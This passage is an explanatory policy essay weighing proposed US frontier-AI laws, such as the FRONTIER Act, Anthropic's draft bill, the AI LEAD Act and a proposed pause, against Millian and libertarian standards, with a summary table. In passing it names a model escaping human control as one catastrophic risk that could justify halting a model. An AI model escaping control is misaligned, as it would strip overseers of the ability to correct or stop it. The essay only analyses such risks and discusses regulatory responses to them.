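The verifier would ask whether the company's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A follower of Nozick would reject this standard as too permissive, because it lets a company endanger bystanders as long as other people gain enough. The standard is also odd for a consequentialist, because it would seem to let the project described earlier skip a $5 billion safeguard worth $50 billion to outsiders, since the project's benefits outweighed its expected harm even without it. A better standard would require every precaution that saves more than it costs.

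The bill contains an unusual safeguard on discretion. The official in charge could raise the coverage thresholds, which would exempt more companies, but the summary includes no power to lower them.

### Who may stop a model

The federal government has already restricted models without any of these laws. According to Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models through a letter that required a special licence for foreign users. Export controls normally govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply them to the mere use of a model.

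The order does badly on nearly every question. It restricted a foreign nurse but not an American terrorist, and the public never saw the evidence. The Cato Institute concluded that powerful officials were making AI policy with few effective constraints. In a post quoted by the R Street Institute, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of R Street called the order "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem" and compared the threat of further orders to a sword of Damocles over every laboratory.

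Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require officials to go to court before halting a frontier model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to show a federal judge a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The danger would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to 50 people. The draft is based on a framework that covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 counts only five such companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

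On paper, this measure limits officials more tightly than any other. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or to the company's evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that the draft does not direct the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The evaluators could also certify themselves and take payment from the companies they check, so the judge might have poor evidence.

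A minimal-state libertarian will like the imminence requirement, which comes close to Rothbard's demand for an immediate threat. A Millian has more reason to object, because the draft applies one test to every danger above its threshold, whereas on Feinberg's scale a graver harm needs less probability. A model certain to injure 51 people next week would qualify, but one with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, or about eight million expected deaths, might not, because a judge could doubt that such an unlikely harm was imminent.

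The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks making officials go to court first is too slow when a mistake could be permanent. He would let them block a model at once and have the company challenge the order quickly afterwards (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would work roughly this way. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

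Police in a minimal state also arrest suspects first and justify the arrest to a judge later, so a libertarian need not object to that sequence. But the penalties are severe, at up to $10 million a day for each violation. Defying an order for 90 days could cost $900 million, and wilful violations would be crimes.

Neither bill clearly prevents another letter like the one in June. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but they could give a different reason for restricting it. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft bars every other agency from suspending a model. But Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft would not replace export controls or other national-security powers. If Cimino is right, an official who expected to lose in court could use those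 powers to avoid going there.

### Lawsuits, tests before release and a pause

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers of any size for careless design, missing warnings or an unreasonably dangerous defect. It easily meets the demand for evidence of harm because someone has already been hurt, and a developer whose product harms no one pays nothing. But the bill also protects customers who chose to use the product, and it would void some contract terms that limit a developer's liability. A minimal-state libertarian would rather let buyer and seller settle those terms and risks themselves. An anarcho-capitalist could accept the claims of injured outsiders, though Rothbard would want stricter proof of causation. Like any liability rule, the bill does little about damage too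 large for any company to pay for.

Hawley also sponsored a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for tests before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them, so the bill is milder than the approval process for new drugs. However, the department would also give Congress options for overseeing superintelligence, and the bill names nationalisation as one.

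The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) opens by listing labour markets and economic competitiveness among its concerns, alongside public safety. A minimal-state libertarian would strike out the first two. A Millian could accept compulsory tests for weapons risks or escape from human control, since nobody can recall a model after its weights are public. But Mill's objection to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison would apply if the tests delayed every model for a long time.

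The Sanders-Casar bill needs far stronger evidence than any of the others because it would impose an indefinite pause on careful and reckless developers alike, with prison terms of up to 20 years. A Millian who put the risk of extinction at 10% and thought a pause would remove most of it could still support one. If the same person accepted a forecast of 0.08%, they should prefer security rules and tests. To persuade a minimal-state libertarian, the bill's supporters would also have to answer the objection that most of the people it threatens with prison are not about to attack anyone.

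This table gives the main objection, if any, that each school would raise:

| Measure | Millian | Minimal-state libertarian | Anarcho-capitalist, if a private firm imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | None serious | Scope: exempts small firms | Evidence: no attack yet |
| FRONTIER Act | Means: may not require cheap safeguards | Harm: trades bystanders' lives for benefits | Evidence, unless an attack is nearly certain |
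| Anthropic's draft | Evidence: bar too high for the gravest risks | Discretion: export controls may survive | Evidence, unless an attack is nearly certain |
| AI LEAD Act | None serious | Means: overrides contracts | Evidence: wants stricter proof of causation |
| Hawley-Blumenthal tests | Means, if tests cause long delays | Harm: includes labour markets | Evidence and means |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Evidence and scope | Evidence, scope and means | Evidence, scope and means |

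### The federal position

Congress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The White House has meanwhile tried to weaken state laws through an executive order that, according to IAPP, threatens states with Justice Department lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. An earlier leaked draft of the order dismissed SB 53 as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. That was a fair challenge to the evidence in 2025, but the break-ins of 2026 have weakened it, and SB 53 requires little more than information.

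The FRONTIER Act would override the central duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Anthropic's draft would do the same, and Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A single federal rule spares companies from following several sets of rules. But if the federal rule is bad, no state can show that another works better, and Hayek expected competition to produce that kind of discovery. Cimino points out that Anthropic's draft keeps state liability law, so injured people could still sue.

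Anthropic has since changed its position. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that the chief executive's latest proposals had been received coolly outside the company. In a post that 凤凰网 reproduces in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), dated 7 December, Amodei promised to support compulsory tests and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum for the states. He also wants waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more capable AI. A fixed wait would leave officials little discretion, but it would delay careful developers as long as careless ones.
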